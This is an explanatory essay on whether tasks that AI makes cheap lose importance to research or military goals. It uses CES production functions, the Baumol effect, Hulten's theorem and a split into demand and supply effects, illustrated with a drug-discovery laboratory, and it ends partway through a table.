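# Demand effects and supply effects: does a task matter less to research or military power once AI does it cheaply?

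## Tasks, goals and the claim that cheap tasks count for less

When a piece of work becomes very cheap, people often end up spending a smaller share of their money on it. Many economists use this pattern to predict that, as artificial intelligence (AI) makes some kinds of work abundant, those kinds of work will matter less and further progress on them will change little. But the fall in spending can have two causes. Buyers may not want much more of what the work produces (a demand effect), or more of the work may add little to the final result because something else limits it (a supply effect). Economics textbooks use neither term in quite this sense.

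Early in the search for a drug, chemists need a short list of molecules that might stick to a protein involved in the disease. Catalogues list billions of molecules, far more than any laboratory can test, so researchers use docking, in which a program tries out the positions a molecule could take in a pocket of the protein and scores the fit. *AI-accelerated protein-ligand docking for SARS-CoV-2 is 100-fold faster* reports a hundredfold speed-up with no significant change in detection. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes a larger saving in computing time. The researchers docked a sample of molecules, trained a model on the scores, used the model to sift 3.5 billion compounds, and then docked only the 5 million most promising. This took about 13,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour), while docking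 everything would have taken roughly 7 million.

A laboratory that screens as many molecules as before will spend less on docking now, but it may not find more drugs, because a molecule with a good score still has to work in cells, in animals and in people. According to *Precision Medicine Through Network Language*, about 90% of the molecules that enter clinical trials never reach approval, mainly because they turn out to be toxic or ineffective. Another hundredfold drop in the cost of docking would yield few extra drugs if trials limit how many are found, but it might yield many more if better computer screening could identify some of those failures before trials.

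The history of drug discovery gives some support to the gloomier reading. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites a review of how far the field's tools had improved: chemists could synthesise perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster, and the cost of testing compounds against proteins had fallen tenfold. Yet the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending fell about 80-fold between 1950 and 2010, a decline known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Enormous savings on several steps can therefore coexist with a worsening overall result. This doesn't prove that the cheap steps had stopped mattering, because nobody knows how many drugs the industry would have found without them, and other things, such as stricter approval rules, may have pushed the numbers down.

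### Tasks, goals and production functions

Docking is a *task*, a piece of work whose output combines with other inputs to produce a *goal*, which here is a new drug. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use farming to explain what stays fixed when technology changes. Tilling the soil is the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and a plough, or with a tractor steered by GPS. Docking likewise remains the same task when a trained model does most of the sifting.

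Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that serve whatever outcome the researchers care about, which can be as narrow as the structure of a single protein or as broad as human longevity or national security. His steps for developing a cancer drug include identifying the mutation that drives the tumour, working out the structure and function of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts that protein with few side effects, and testing the compound in cells, animals and humans.

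A *production function* is a rule for calculating how much of the goal results from given amounts of each task. A recipe is a simple example: 500 grams of flour, a sachet of yeast and an hour in the oven make one loaf. The rule matters here because it determines how much more of the goal results when one task becomes plentiful and the others do not.

### Complements and substitutes

Left and right shoes are *complements*, because one is of little use without the other. Someone with ten left shoes and one right shoe has one pair, and another ninety left shoes will not change that. Butter and margarine are *substitutes* in most cooking, because a cook with plenty of margarine hardly notices a shortage of butter. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between. A restaurant with too few waiters can get by with more cooks and a buffet, but only up to a point.

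When inputs are strong complements, the scarcest one limits output. Economists call it a *bottleneck* or *weak link*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) retells a standard illustration, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, rubber seals made brittle by the cold leaked and destroyed the whole craft, despite the quality of its engines and computers.

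Economists measure where a pair of inputs lies with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Suppose one task becomes one percent cheaper relative to another. Someone who wants to reach the goal at the lowest cost will then shift the mix towards the cheaper task by σ percent. The *CES function* (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is the production function in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. For two tasks it reads:

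Y = [a·x₁^ρ + (1−a)·x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here Y is the amount of the goal, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two tasks, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the first task. The parameter ρ can take any value up to 1; negative values give a σ below 1. The table shows how Y changes as x₁ grows, with x₂ fixed at 1 and the two tasks weighted equally.

| σ | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 10 | x₁ = 100 | x₁ without limit |
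|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

When σ is near 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so more of the first adds nothing. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase helps a good deal but the next hardly helps at all, because Y can never exceed 2. At exactly 1, the formula becomes its limiting case, the Cobb-Douglas function x₁^a·x₂^(1−a), and each tenfold increase in the first task multiplies Y by the same factor. Above 1, neither task is essential, and an abundant task can produce almost all of Y by itself.

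Economists usually call inputs "complements" when σ is below 1 and "substitutes" when it is above 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023) write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that, by this standard, labour and capital in today's economy are complements or at the borderline, so the scarcer of the two limits output. According to Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential when σ among tasks is below 1, meaning that total output would stay finite even with infinite output of all tasks but one.

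The elasticity also determines how spending changes. Suppose two tasks each take up half of a budget and one becomes a hundred times cheaper. If σ is 0.5, the buyer uses ten times as much of it relative to the other task, so its share of the budget drops from a half to about 9%. If σ is 1, the relative quantity rises a hundredfold and the share stays at a half. If σ is 2, the cheaper task takes up about 99% of the budget. A price cut therefore shrinks a task's share only when the two tasks are complements.

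### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol built a theory of growth on this kind of shift. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour of work rises steadily, such as manufacturing, and activities where it can barely rise, such as live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would object to attempts to reduce that. Wages in the two sectors have to move roughly together, or the musicians would leave for the factories. So when rising factory productivity pulls up wages, a factory's cost per item stays flat while the cost of a concert climbs without limit.

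If buyers cut back on concerts in proportion to the rise in their price, spending on the two sectors stays in a constant ratio, and concert output shrinks relative to factory output. Baumol thought this had happened to large stately houses and was happening to the theatre. But if buyers keep buying the two in the old proportions, or want more of the slow sector's output as they grow richer, as he believed they did with higher education, workers move from the fast sector to the slow one.

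In that case growth fades too. Baumol's model gives the economy a growth rate of r/(1 + K·e^(rt)) after t years, where r is the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector and K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. If r is 2% and the workforce starts out evenly split, the economy grows by 1% a year at first and by about 0.24% a year a century later, even though productivity in the fast sector is still growing by 2% a year.

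The *Baumol effect* is the rise in the share of spending that goes to activities whose productivity grows slowly. Forecasters of AI base their argument on the corresponding fall in the share of activities that improve fast. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. They write total output as a CES combination of goods with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. As machines multiply, the goods they make become cheap and lose share, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They cite agriculture and manufacturing as precedents, since both sectors' shares of national income have fallen for decades.

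Computers are the most striking precedent. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. In slides for a talk of the same title, he shows that information technology has earned only a few percent of national income since the 1980s, because falling prices offset rising quantities. He concludes, as a rule of thumb, that because software is about 2% of the economy, even infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer.

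That rule holds only for a particular degree of complementarity. In the CES function, infinite output of a task with a 2% share raises the total by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. The gain is about 8% if σ is 0.8, and it has no upper limit if σ is 1 or more. So the forecast depends on the elasticity, which cannot be inferred from the 2% share alone.

Productivity gains in a task can make people much better off even as the task's share of spending falls toward zero. Coey (2025) imagines an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where productivity rises in code alone. If people want the two in fixed proportions, nearly everyone ends up building houses, growth falls to zero, and people end up twice as well off as they started. If the elasticity of substitution σ is instead 0.9, with equal weights in the CES function, code's share of spending still falls toward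 zero and growth still stops, but people end up about a thousand times better off. Coey concludes that low growth caused by the Baumol effect is no evidence against a transformed economy. That seems right, though it leaves open which of the two cases is closer to our own economy.

### Goals other than consumption

In Coey's economy, houses and code are complements because of what people want. Someone with plenty of code and a leaking roof would rather have a better roof. Docking and clinical trials may also be complements, but because a computer score can't capture everything a molecule will do in a human body. That limit comes from biology and current methods, so evidence on how households spend their money is irrelevant to it.

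National accounts don't separate the two reasons. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) observes that gross domestic product (GDP) records market transactions, which reflect both producers' technology and buyers' tastes. The same post notes that semiconductors kept a modest share of GDP while their output, adjusted for quality, grew enormously. That share would look the same whether buyers had less and less use for extra computing power or had plenty of use for it but lacked the programs, data or trained staff to put it to work.

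The difference matters in practice for a research laboratory or an army. A household stops buying lamps once every room has enough light, but a state in an arms race has no such stopping point, because how much is enough depends on what its rival has. Research and development makes up only about 3% of the economy, by Benjamin Jones's figure, but that small share doesn't mean it has little importance here. A comment on the forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* argues that automating research in a few strategic fields, such as chip design and military technology, would add more to national power than automating work throughout the economy, even if the latter did more for economic growth. The comment offers no estimate, but its distinction between national power and economic growth is sound.

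A task that AI does cheaply still counts for less if the technique itself has a bottleneck. Jones applies a CES function directly to research, without consumers, and finds that each further improvement in AI at a given set of tasks speeds up progress by less than the one before. This result follows from his assumption that research tasks are complements. Whether they are, and how strongly, is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between drug design and software, or between software and war.

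When AI makes a task cheap, we need to ask whether the task becomes less important to the goal, on some sensible measure of importance. If it does, we also need to ask whether this is because people want little more of what the task produces or because of how the task combines with everything else the goal requires.

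## What it means for a task to be important

Whether a task still matters once AI does it cheaply depends partly on how we measure importance. At least four measures make sense, and after a large improvement they can differ by a factor of fifty or more.

The *cost share* is the fraction of spending on a goal, or of working time, that goes to the task. Anyone with the accounts can calculate it, which helps explain why so many forecasts rely on it. The *output elasticity* is the percentage by which output toward the goal rises when the amount of the task done rises by one percent. A manager deciding whether to pay for slightly more work on the task needs this number but can't read it directly from the accounts.

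The two remaining measures are losses. The first is how much the goal measure would drop if the task fell back to its level before AI improved it. This is what the improvement has contributed so far, and it roughly indicates how far behind a competitor without AI would be. The second is how much the goal measure would drop if neither people nor machines did the task. The second loss is usually larger, because a laboratory that loses only its software can still put people back on the task.

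### One task improves a hundredfold

Take a laboratory whose output depends equally on two tasks, screening molecules and testing the promising ones. Both start at level 1, and output follows the CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, so the tasks are complements. With these values the function simplifies to:

Y = 2 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

Here Y is output, x₁ is the amount of screening, and x₂ is the amount of testing. At the start, Y is 1 and one percent more screening raises Y by about half a percent, so the output elasticity of screening is 50%.

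Now suppose AI raises screening to 100 while testing stays at 1. Output rises to 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 1.98. The output elasticity of screening, which equals (1/x₁)/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂), falls to about 1%, so 1% more screening adds about 0.01% to output.

Measured by output elasticity, screening now hardly matters. But if it went back to its old level, output would fall by about half, from 1.98 to 1, and if it stopped, output would fall to zero. A director with a spare million dollars should therefore spend it on testing, but should not cancel the screening software to save money.

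The cost share depends on how the lab sets its budget. If the lab keeps paying for the same two teams, screening still accounts for half of spending, a share fifty times its output elasticity. An extra dollar for testing would then raise output a hundred times as much as an extra dollar for screening.

The table shows the same hundredfold improvement for other values of σ, with testing still fixed at 1.

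| σ | Output after the improvement | Output elasticity of screening | Loss if screening returned to its old level | Loss if screening stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 91% | 97% | 99% |

When σ is 1, the output elasticity does not change. When σ is 2, screening becomes more important at the margin than it was before AI, but this is also the only case in the table where the laboratory could produce anything without screening. Testing alone would still yield a quarter of the original output.

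The figures for a complete stop are less reliable than the rest, because they require using the CES formula to extrapolate to a situation nobody has observed. Economists estimate σ from ordinary changes in prices and quantities. A real laboratory that stopped screening could still test molecules at random and would occasionally find something.

### When the budget can move

The opposite extreme from a laboratory with two fixed teams is one with a single budget that moves freely between the tasks. Suppose the budget is 2 and at first buys one unit of each task. After the improvement, money spent on screening buys a hundred times as much, so with σ at 0.5, screening's share of the budget falls to about 9%, as calculated earlier. The laboratory then gets 18 units of screening and 1.8 of testing, and output rises to about 3.3.

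The gain is larger than with fixed teams because the savings on screening go toward more testing. The output elasticity of screening is also about 9%, instead of the 1% it reached with fixed teams.

Moving the budget also changes how much the laboratory would lose without the AI. If the AI disappeared and the laboratory could return to its old split, output would fall from 3.3 to 1, a loss of 70%. If the AI failed overnight and the money stayed where it was, the laboratory would have only 0.18 units of screening, and output would fall to 0.33, a third of what it was before the AI. An organisation can therefore depend heavily on a task that makes up a small share of its costs, especially when it has spent the savings on something else.

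Forecasters of AI face the same choice between the two extremes. *GATE* (2025) models how AI automation affects the economy. By default, the model lets workers move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, but it also has a setting in which nobody moves. The paper describes the default as possibly "relatively aggressive" about the pace of AI's economic impact, because displaced workers relieve the bottlenecks in the tasks that AI can't do. How quickly workers could move in practice depends on the work. A specialist in molecular docking can't start running clinical trials next month, but a university can train fewer docking specialists and more trial staff over ten years.

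### Hulten's theorem

The cost share and the output elasticity were both 9% when money could move freely, because a laboratory that spends its budget well keeps moving money until the last dollar adds as much to output in one task as in the other. A 1% increase in a task with a 9% share is then worth as much as a 0.09% increase in the budget, and it raises output by 0.09%.

The economist Charles Hulten published a version of this result for whole economies in 1978. *Hulten's theorem* gives the effect on total output of a small change in one producer's productivity:

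d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ

Here Y is total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%.

*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that in a perfectly competitive economy, where no buyer or seller can influence prices, the effect of a small change doesn't depend on how easily buyers can find alternatives, how long the supply chains are or how fast workers change jobs. The last dollar is worth the same everywhere, so moving a few dollars around in response to the change makes no noticeable difference.

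The theorem can fail even for small changes if competition is imperfect. A seller with market power charges more than a product costs to make, so what buyers spend on it no longer measures what more of it would add. The theorem can also fail when production changes in jumps. Baqaee and three colleagues found that Belgian manufacturers' costs per unit rose by about 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers they lost and fell by a similar amount for each 1% they gained. Under the theorem's assumptions, the effect would be zero.

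Research and military budgets meet the theorem's conditions less closely than most industries do. Nobody sells scientific discoveries or victories in a competitive market, and committees and ministries often repeat last year's allocations. A task's cost share in such a budget is still evidence about its output elasticity, but weaker evidence than an industry's share of sales. The laboratory with fixed teams, where cost share and elasticity differ fiftyfold, is an extreme case.

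### Why the theorem fails for large changes

Even in a perfectly competitive economy, the theorem describes only small changes, because a large change alters the share itself. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares the supermarket chain Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of about 4% of American GDP, so they are equally important by Hulten's theorem. But losing a large part of the electricity supply would be far worse than losing a large part of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another shop, while factories can't run without power.

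Oil and gas has about the same sales as retail trade. In a simulation of the American economy using data on 88 industries, small changes in productivity have similar effects in the two industries, but a large fall does much more damage in oil and gas.

They give two reasons. First, nearly every producer uses energy and few can replace it quickly, so households can't avoid the effects of a shortage by buying different products. In a simplified version of their model where all producers depend on energy equally, the result depends on producers' ability to replace energy and not on households' willingness to switch between products. If only some producers need energy, households can switch to the products of the others, which reduces the harm from a shortage. Second, the economy can't get much more oil by moving workers into oil production, because the limiting resource is in the ground.

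The oil crises of the 1970s show the size of the error. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend over the crisis years. With the 1972 share, Hulten's theorem puts the loss at 1.8% of 13%, or 0.23% of world output. They improve on this by averaging the shares from before and after:

change in log Y ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × change in log A

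The average share is 4.7%, which almost triples the estimated loss, to 0.61%. According to Baqaee, another shock of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

AI makes a task abundant, so its effect is more like that of an oil glut than an oil crisis. When tasks are complements, abundance lowers a task's share, and further increases in the task add less to output. A shortage raises the share, so further losses do more damage. In the laboratory with fixed teams, a hundredfold increase in screening less than doubles output, but a hundredfold decrease from the original level would cut output by 98%.

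For the same reason, a forecaster who uses the old share will overestimate the effect of a large improvement in a complement. In the laboratory with a movable budget, using the original 50% share gives a tenfold increase in output (100 to the power 0.5), while using the final 9% share gives output about 1.5 times its original level. Using the average of the two shares gives 3.9 times, much closer to the true figure of 3.3 but still too high. An exact answer would require applying the theorem repeatedly in tiny steps, using the current share at each step.

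The speed at which the share changes depends on whether resources can move. Baqaee and Farhi derive formulas for the same two extremes as in the laboratory. If λ is a producer's share, then for a small rise in the logarithm of its productivity the share changes at the rate:

- λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ) if workers can't move
- λ(1 − λ)(σ − 1) if workers move freely

With σ at 0.5, the share falls twice as fast when workers can't move as when they can. When σ is near zero, the gap is much larger. So strong complementarity alone is not enough to make Hulten's theorem badly wrong, because workers who can move will go to whatever has become the weak link. Baqaee and Farhi consider fixed labour more realistic in the short run and mobile labour in the medium and long run.

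How easily one task can substitute for another also depends on how finely the work is divided. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements for one another, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. The same probably holds for tasks. Docking programs are close substitutes for one another, so one that became a little better could take over most of the work, but screening as a whole has no such substitute. An elasticity estimated at one level of detail therefore shouldn't be applied at another.

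### Inferring gains from time shares

Surveys of AI users often collect two numbers, how much of their time a task takes and how much faster AI makes it. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out what these numbers imply for total output. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Working time takes the place of the laboratory's movable budget. If a worker divides it sensibly between the tasks that AI speeds up and all the others, then:

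output after / output before = [(1 − s) + s·β^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of the worker's time that the sped-up tasks took before AI, β is the factor by which AI speeds them up, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest. At σ = 1 the formula becomes β^s. For the laboratory, where s is 50%, β is 100 and σ is 0.5, it gives the familiar 3.3.

If the tasks are perfect complements, output rises by a factor of 1/[(1 − s) + s/β], because people do the same work in less time and use the time saved to do more of everything in the old proportions. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, output rises by a factor of β, because people drop every other task. The true gain lies between these bounds, which can be very far apart.

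Many surveys measure the time share after people have adopted AI, when they have already changed what they do. Cunningham's formula for recovering the earlier share is:

s₀/(1 − s₀) = [s₁/(1 − s₁)] × β^(1−σ)

where s₀ is the share before adoption and s₁ the share after it. The table gives his results for a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take 10% of working time.

| σ | Gain in output if the 10% is from before adoption | Gain in output if the 10% is from after adoption |
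|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

A researcher who assumes that time shares stay constant will calculate a gain of 17.5% in every row. If the tasks are substitutes, this estimate is too low when the share is measured before adoption, because it leaves out the time that people will move into the improved task. It is too high when the share is measured after adoption, because people have filled part of that time with work they didn't value enough to do before. If the tasks are complements, the estimate is too high with the earlier share and too low with the later one.

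Cunningham illustrates the problem with a machine that turns lead into gold and lowers its price by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so judged by their old spending, the invention is nearly worthless to them. Once gold is cheap, they may buy gold pipes and pans and spend 1% of their income on it. Those purchases would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so judged by their new spending, the invention seems to have doubled their income. Neither figure is right, because people who buy a gold pan would have been nearly as happy with a steel one.

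He gives a similar example from his own work. Suppose he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT, and they would have taken him eight hours without it. He seems to be doing sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if he also spent five minutes a day on them before ChatGPT, then σ is 1 and the formula gives a gain of about 5%. If σ is 2, the gain is about 1%.

A researcher who knows the shares before and after a speed-up can work out σ. In the laboratory, screening and testing start with equal shares and end with a ratio of 1 to 10. The hundredfold speed-up has cut the ratio tenfold, so σ is 0.5, and the total gain follows from the formula. This works only if σ stays the same throughout, which it may not. Gold, for example, has to become very cheap before anyone makes pans out of it, so an elasticity measured at today's price would miss most of the change. For large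 speed-ups, Cunningham therefore recommends tracing how much time people would give to a task at every level of speed.

Published estimates depend on which share is used. In *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks people brought to it would have taken without AI, compared this with the time they actually took, and scaled the savings up to the whole economy. As Cunningham reads it, people use Claude for about 25% of their tasks and save 80% of the time on those, so they save about 20% of their time overall.

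That calculation holds the list of tasks fixed, as if the tasks were perfect complements, and gives 25% more output. (Cunningham attributes this result to a σ of 1, but his formula gives about 50% for that value.) With a σ of 2, output doubles if the 25% share of working time describes how people worked before Claude, but rises by only 25% if it describes how they work now. Cunningham guesses that people mostly use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise do, which favours the lower figures.

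Some evidence supports this guess. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and where Cunningham works, reports that some software developers in its study switched to tasks that suited AI once they had AI agents. Time saved on those tasks may therefore differ from value gained. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work, since the time savings could include extra tasks that hadn't been worth doing before. People may not judge either number well, but asking both questions at least separates speed from value.

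Cunningham also proposes an experiment in which researchers add a small delay to every task done with AI, such as a minute of puzzles to prove that the user is human, and see which tasks people give up. If people give up a task to avoid a minute's delay, it was worth little to them, even if it would have taken many hours by hand.

### Weighting tasks by 2020 wages

Forecasts often describe AI's abilities as a percentage of tasks, which requires deciding how much each task counts. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) weights tasks by wages. Its main forecast is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses the same measure. "Cognitive tasks" covers everything the brain does at work, such as a plumber deciding which pipe to open.

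The weight of a task is the share of all pay in 2020 that people earned while doing it. If every worker spent one hour of an eight-hour day on email, email would have a weight of 12.5%. "20% of tasks" therefore means tasks that accounted for 20% of pay in 2020, whether these are a few large tasks or thousands of small ones. Davidson puts world GDP at roughly $100 trillion, about half of which goes to workers, so 20% of tasks are worth about $10 trillion a year.

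"Readily" adds the condition that companies can make the necessary changes to their software and working methods within a year, and profit from doing so. For AI to automate a task fully, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

Davidson also defines a task's weight more precisely, as the output elasticity of GDP with respect to that task in 2020. By Hulten's theorem, the two definitions agree if the economy uses its resources efficiently. So the weights are a good guide to what slightly better performance of each task would have added to GDP in 2020, but a poor guide to what happens when AI performs a task a hundred times better.

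A task's weight can be thought of as the amount of human labour that automating it frees. If AI takes over 20% of the work, people can move to the other 80% and do 1.25 times as much of it. If AI also does 1.25 times as much of its own share, total output rises by 25%. Davidson does the same calculation for 90% of tasks and gets a tenfold rise. That would mean growth of about 1% a year if spread over 300 years, but more than 20% a year if it happened over ten. He uses this comparison to answer the objection that the world has already automated most of the work of 1700 without explosive growth.

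Davidson fixes the weights at their 2020 values because the Baumol effect would otherwise keep shifting them from automated tasks to tasks that resist automation. Continually updated weights would be a strange measure of AI's abilities. In the laboratory with fixed teams, AI that can do all the screening can do 50% of the work by the original weights. If the weights followed the output elasticities, this figure would fall to 1% after the hundredfold improvement, even though the AI had become better.

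Fixed weights stop describing the economy as it changes. By the old weights, it would still be true that AI can do half of the laboratory's tasks, but it would be a mistake to conclude that further progress on those tasks affects half of the output. Over a few decades, old weights can be quite misleading. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that American productivity would have grown by about 87% from 1948 to 2014 if every industry had improved as it did but had kept its 1948 share of the economy. Productivity actually grew by 68%, and the Baumol effect accounts for the difference.

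A list of tasks from 2020 also leaves out new kinds of work, and Davidson grants that this objection has some force. If people invent work that AI can't do, he suggests treating it as a new use of an old task that AI can't do, and assuming stronger complementarity (a lower ρ in the CES function). If AI makes new kinds of work possible, he suggests treating them as extra output from tasks that AI already does, and assuming weaker complementarity (a higher ρ). Both suggestions are reasonable, but they move ρ in opposite directions, so anyone using them must first guess which kind of new work will be more common.

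The 2020 weights are also specific to GDP. For research and development, Davidson defines a separate set of weights, based on how much each task adds to research output or on what researchers earn while doing it. The two sets can differ greatly. AI that handled all the world's bookkeeping and customer service would score well on the economy-wide measure but might do almost nothing to speed up drug discovery.

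## Demand effects and supply effects, and how to tell them apart

A *demand effect* is a change in a task's share of spending caused by what buyers want as prices fall and incomes rise. A *supply effect* is a change in a task's importance caused by the technical process of producing the goal, while people want the goal as much as before.

Suppose flour becomes much cheaper. A family may spend a smaller share of its budget on bread because it doesn't want to eat more, which is a demand effect. A bakery whose only oven already runs day and night may also spend less on flour, because more flour wouldn't let it bake more bread. This is a supply effect, and it would happen even if customers wanted more bread.

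Economists who study *structural change*, the movement of work from farms to factories and later to services, use similar words differently. In "supply-side" theories, productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others, which changes relative prices (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020, *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*). In "demand-side" theories, people buy different things as they get richer. Both count as demand effects in the sense used here, because in both the shares change through what buyers choose to buy.

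### What buyers want

When the price of a product falls, spending on it falls too, unless people buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. If the price halves and people buy 50% more, they spend a quarter less.

How much more people buy of a product when it gets cheaper depends on what it competes with. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, fitted a model of household choices to the American economy since the Second World War. They found that goods and services are complements, so the share of spending on goods falls as goods become relatively cheap. But they found that services with fast productivity growth and services with slow productivity growth are substitutes, so a service that becomes cheap can take spending away from one that doesn't.

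Higher income changes the shares even if relative prices stay the same. A product's *income elasticity* is the percentage increase in how much of it people buy when their total spending rises by 1%. For the average American household, Comin and colleagues estimate it at 0.37 for farm products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A household whose budget grows by 10% therefore buys only 3.7% more farm products, and their share of its budget shrinks. The elasticity also depends on how rich the buyers are. For manufactured goods in 2000, it was 1.15 in Tanzania and 0.95 in the Netherlands, so higher income raised their share of spending in Tanzania and lowered it in the Netherlands.

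Buyers may eventually reach *satiation*, where they want no more. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing and then the harvesting, and the former workers earn nothing. The owners of the machines want ten fish and ten coconuts each, and once they have them, nobody with money wants anything more. The former workers may be hungry, but they have no income to spend. A demand effect can therefore depend on who has money as well as on what people want.

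New products draw money away from old ones. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell imagines a people whose only consumer good is the horse. They would rather have five horses than one, but no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. Once they could buy medicine and telephones, they would spend a smaller share of their money on horses, even if the price of horses stayed the same. New products can also revive spending on an old task. Streaming video takes far more computing than a phone call, so a phone that can show films gives its owner a reason to buy more computing power.

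### How tasks produce the goal

Screening and testing are complements in the laboratory with two fixed teams, so limited testing capacity held output back. If the laboratory hired more testers, extra screening would become more valuable again.

The screening task itself has *diminishing returns*, which more testers would not fix. Docking more molecules turns up better ones, but progress keeps slowing. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of a million molecules will on average lie about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred million about 5.7. A search a hundred times larger thus improves the best score by about 17%. Actual binding would probably improve less, because some molecules get top scores through scoring errors.

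Complementarity and diminishing returns make a task less important at the margin as it becomes abundant, but redesigning the process can make the task more important. When docking took a lot of computing time, researchers had reason to dock only a limited set of compounds. Now that it takes little, they can search catalogues of billions of molecules, most of which nobody has made yet, and order only the most promising.

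Until people redesign the work, AI's ability to do a task easily may make no difference. Trammell tells a story about Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, who had to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it on a video call. A language model could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its choice of terms before the call, which would have taken longer than writing the email herself. A forecaster who looked at each task separately would have expected AI to double her productivity, but it didn't save her any time.

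Trammell concludes that automation's effects may arrive later than task-based forecasts suggest, because AI has to handle both the email and the call before anyone notices a benefit. He expects the effects to be more sudden when they arrive.

In the CES function, a redesign of this kind raises σ, the elasticity of substitution, or gives the cheap task a larger weight. An estimate of σ from a period when nobody reorganised the work will therefore tend to be too low for the long run.

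### Splitting a fall in share into two factors

If a task serves only one goal, we can write its share of all spending in the economy as a product:

task's share of the economy = D × c

D is the share of all spending that goes to the goal, and c is the task's share of spending on that goal. The formula holds by definition, since spending on the goal cancels when we multiply the two fractions. For a task that serves several goals, such as writing emails, we calculate D × c for each goal and add them up.

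To compare two dates, we divide the later share by the earlier one:

later share / earlier share = (D₁/D₀) × (c₁/c₀)

Suppose people spend 20% of their money on a goal and the task makes up 50% of its cost, so the task's share of the economy is 10%. Later, they spend 10% on the goal and the task makes up 20% of its cost, so the task's share has fallen to 2%, a factor of 5. A factor of 2 comes from demand, because people spend half as large a share on the goal, and a factor of 2.5 comes from supply, because the task makes up a smaller part of the cost. On a logarithmic scale, demand accounts for 43% of the fall and supply for 57%.

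For an actor with a single goal, such as a laboratory looking for one cancer drug, only the factor of 2.5 bears on the task's technical importance. The factor of 2 reflects the fact that other people now prefer to spend their money on other things. Even the factor of 2.5 is a reliable guide only if the laboratory spends its budget well, because the cost share and the output elasticity can otherwise differ greatly.

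The two factors are also linked. A cheaper task makes the goal itself cheaper, and buyers respond to that. Suppose the task's price falls by a factor of β, and let η be the elasticity of substitution between the goal and everything else people buy. While σ describes the technique of production, η describes tastes. If incomes have no separate effect on the shares, then:

- c₁/(1 − c₁) = [c₀/(1 − c₀)] × β^(σ−1)
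- G = [(1 − c₀) + c₀·β^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))
- D₁/(1 − D₁) = [D₀/(1 − D₀)] × G^(η−1)

G is the factor by which the goal becomes cheaper. The table applies these formulas to a task that becomes a hundred times cheaper. As in the example above, the goal starts at 20% of all spending and the task at half of the goal's cost.

| σ (technique) | η (tastes) | Goal's share of all spending | Task's share of the goal's cost | Task's share of all spending |
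|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45% | 9% | 4.1% |
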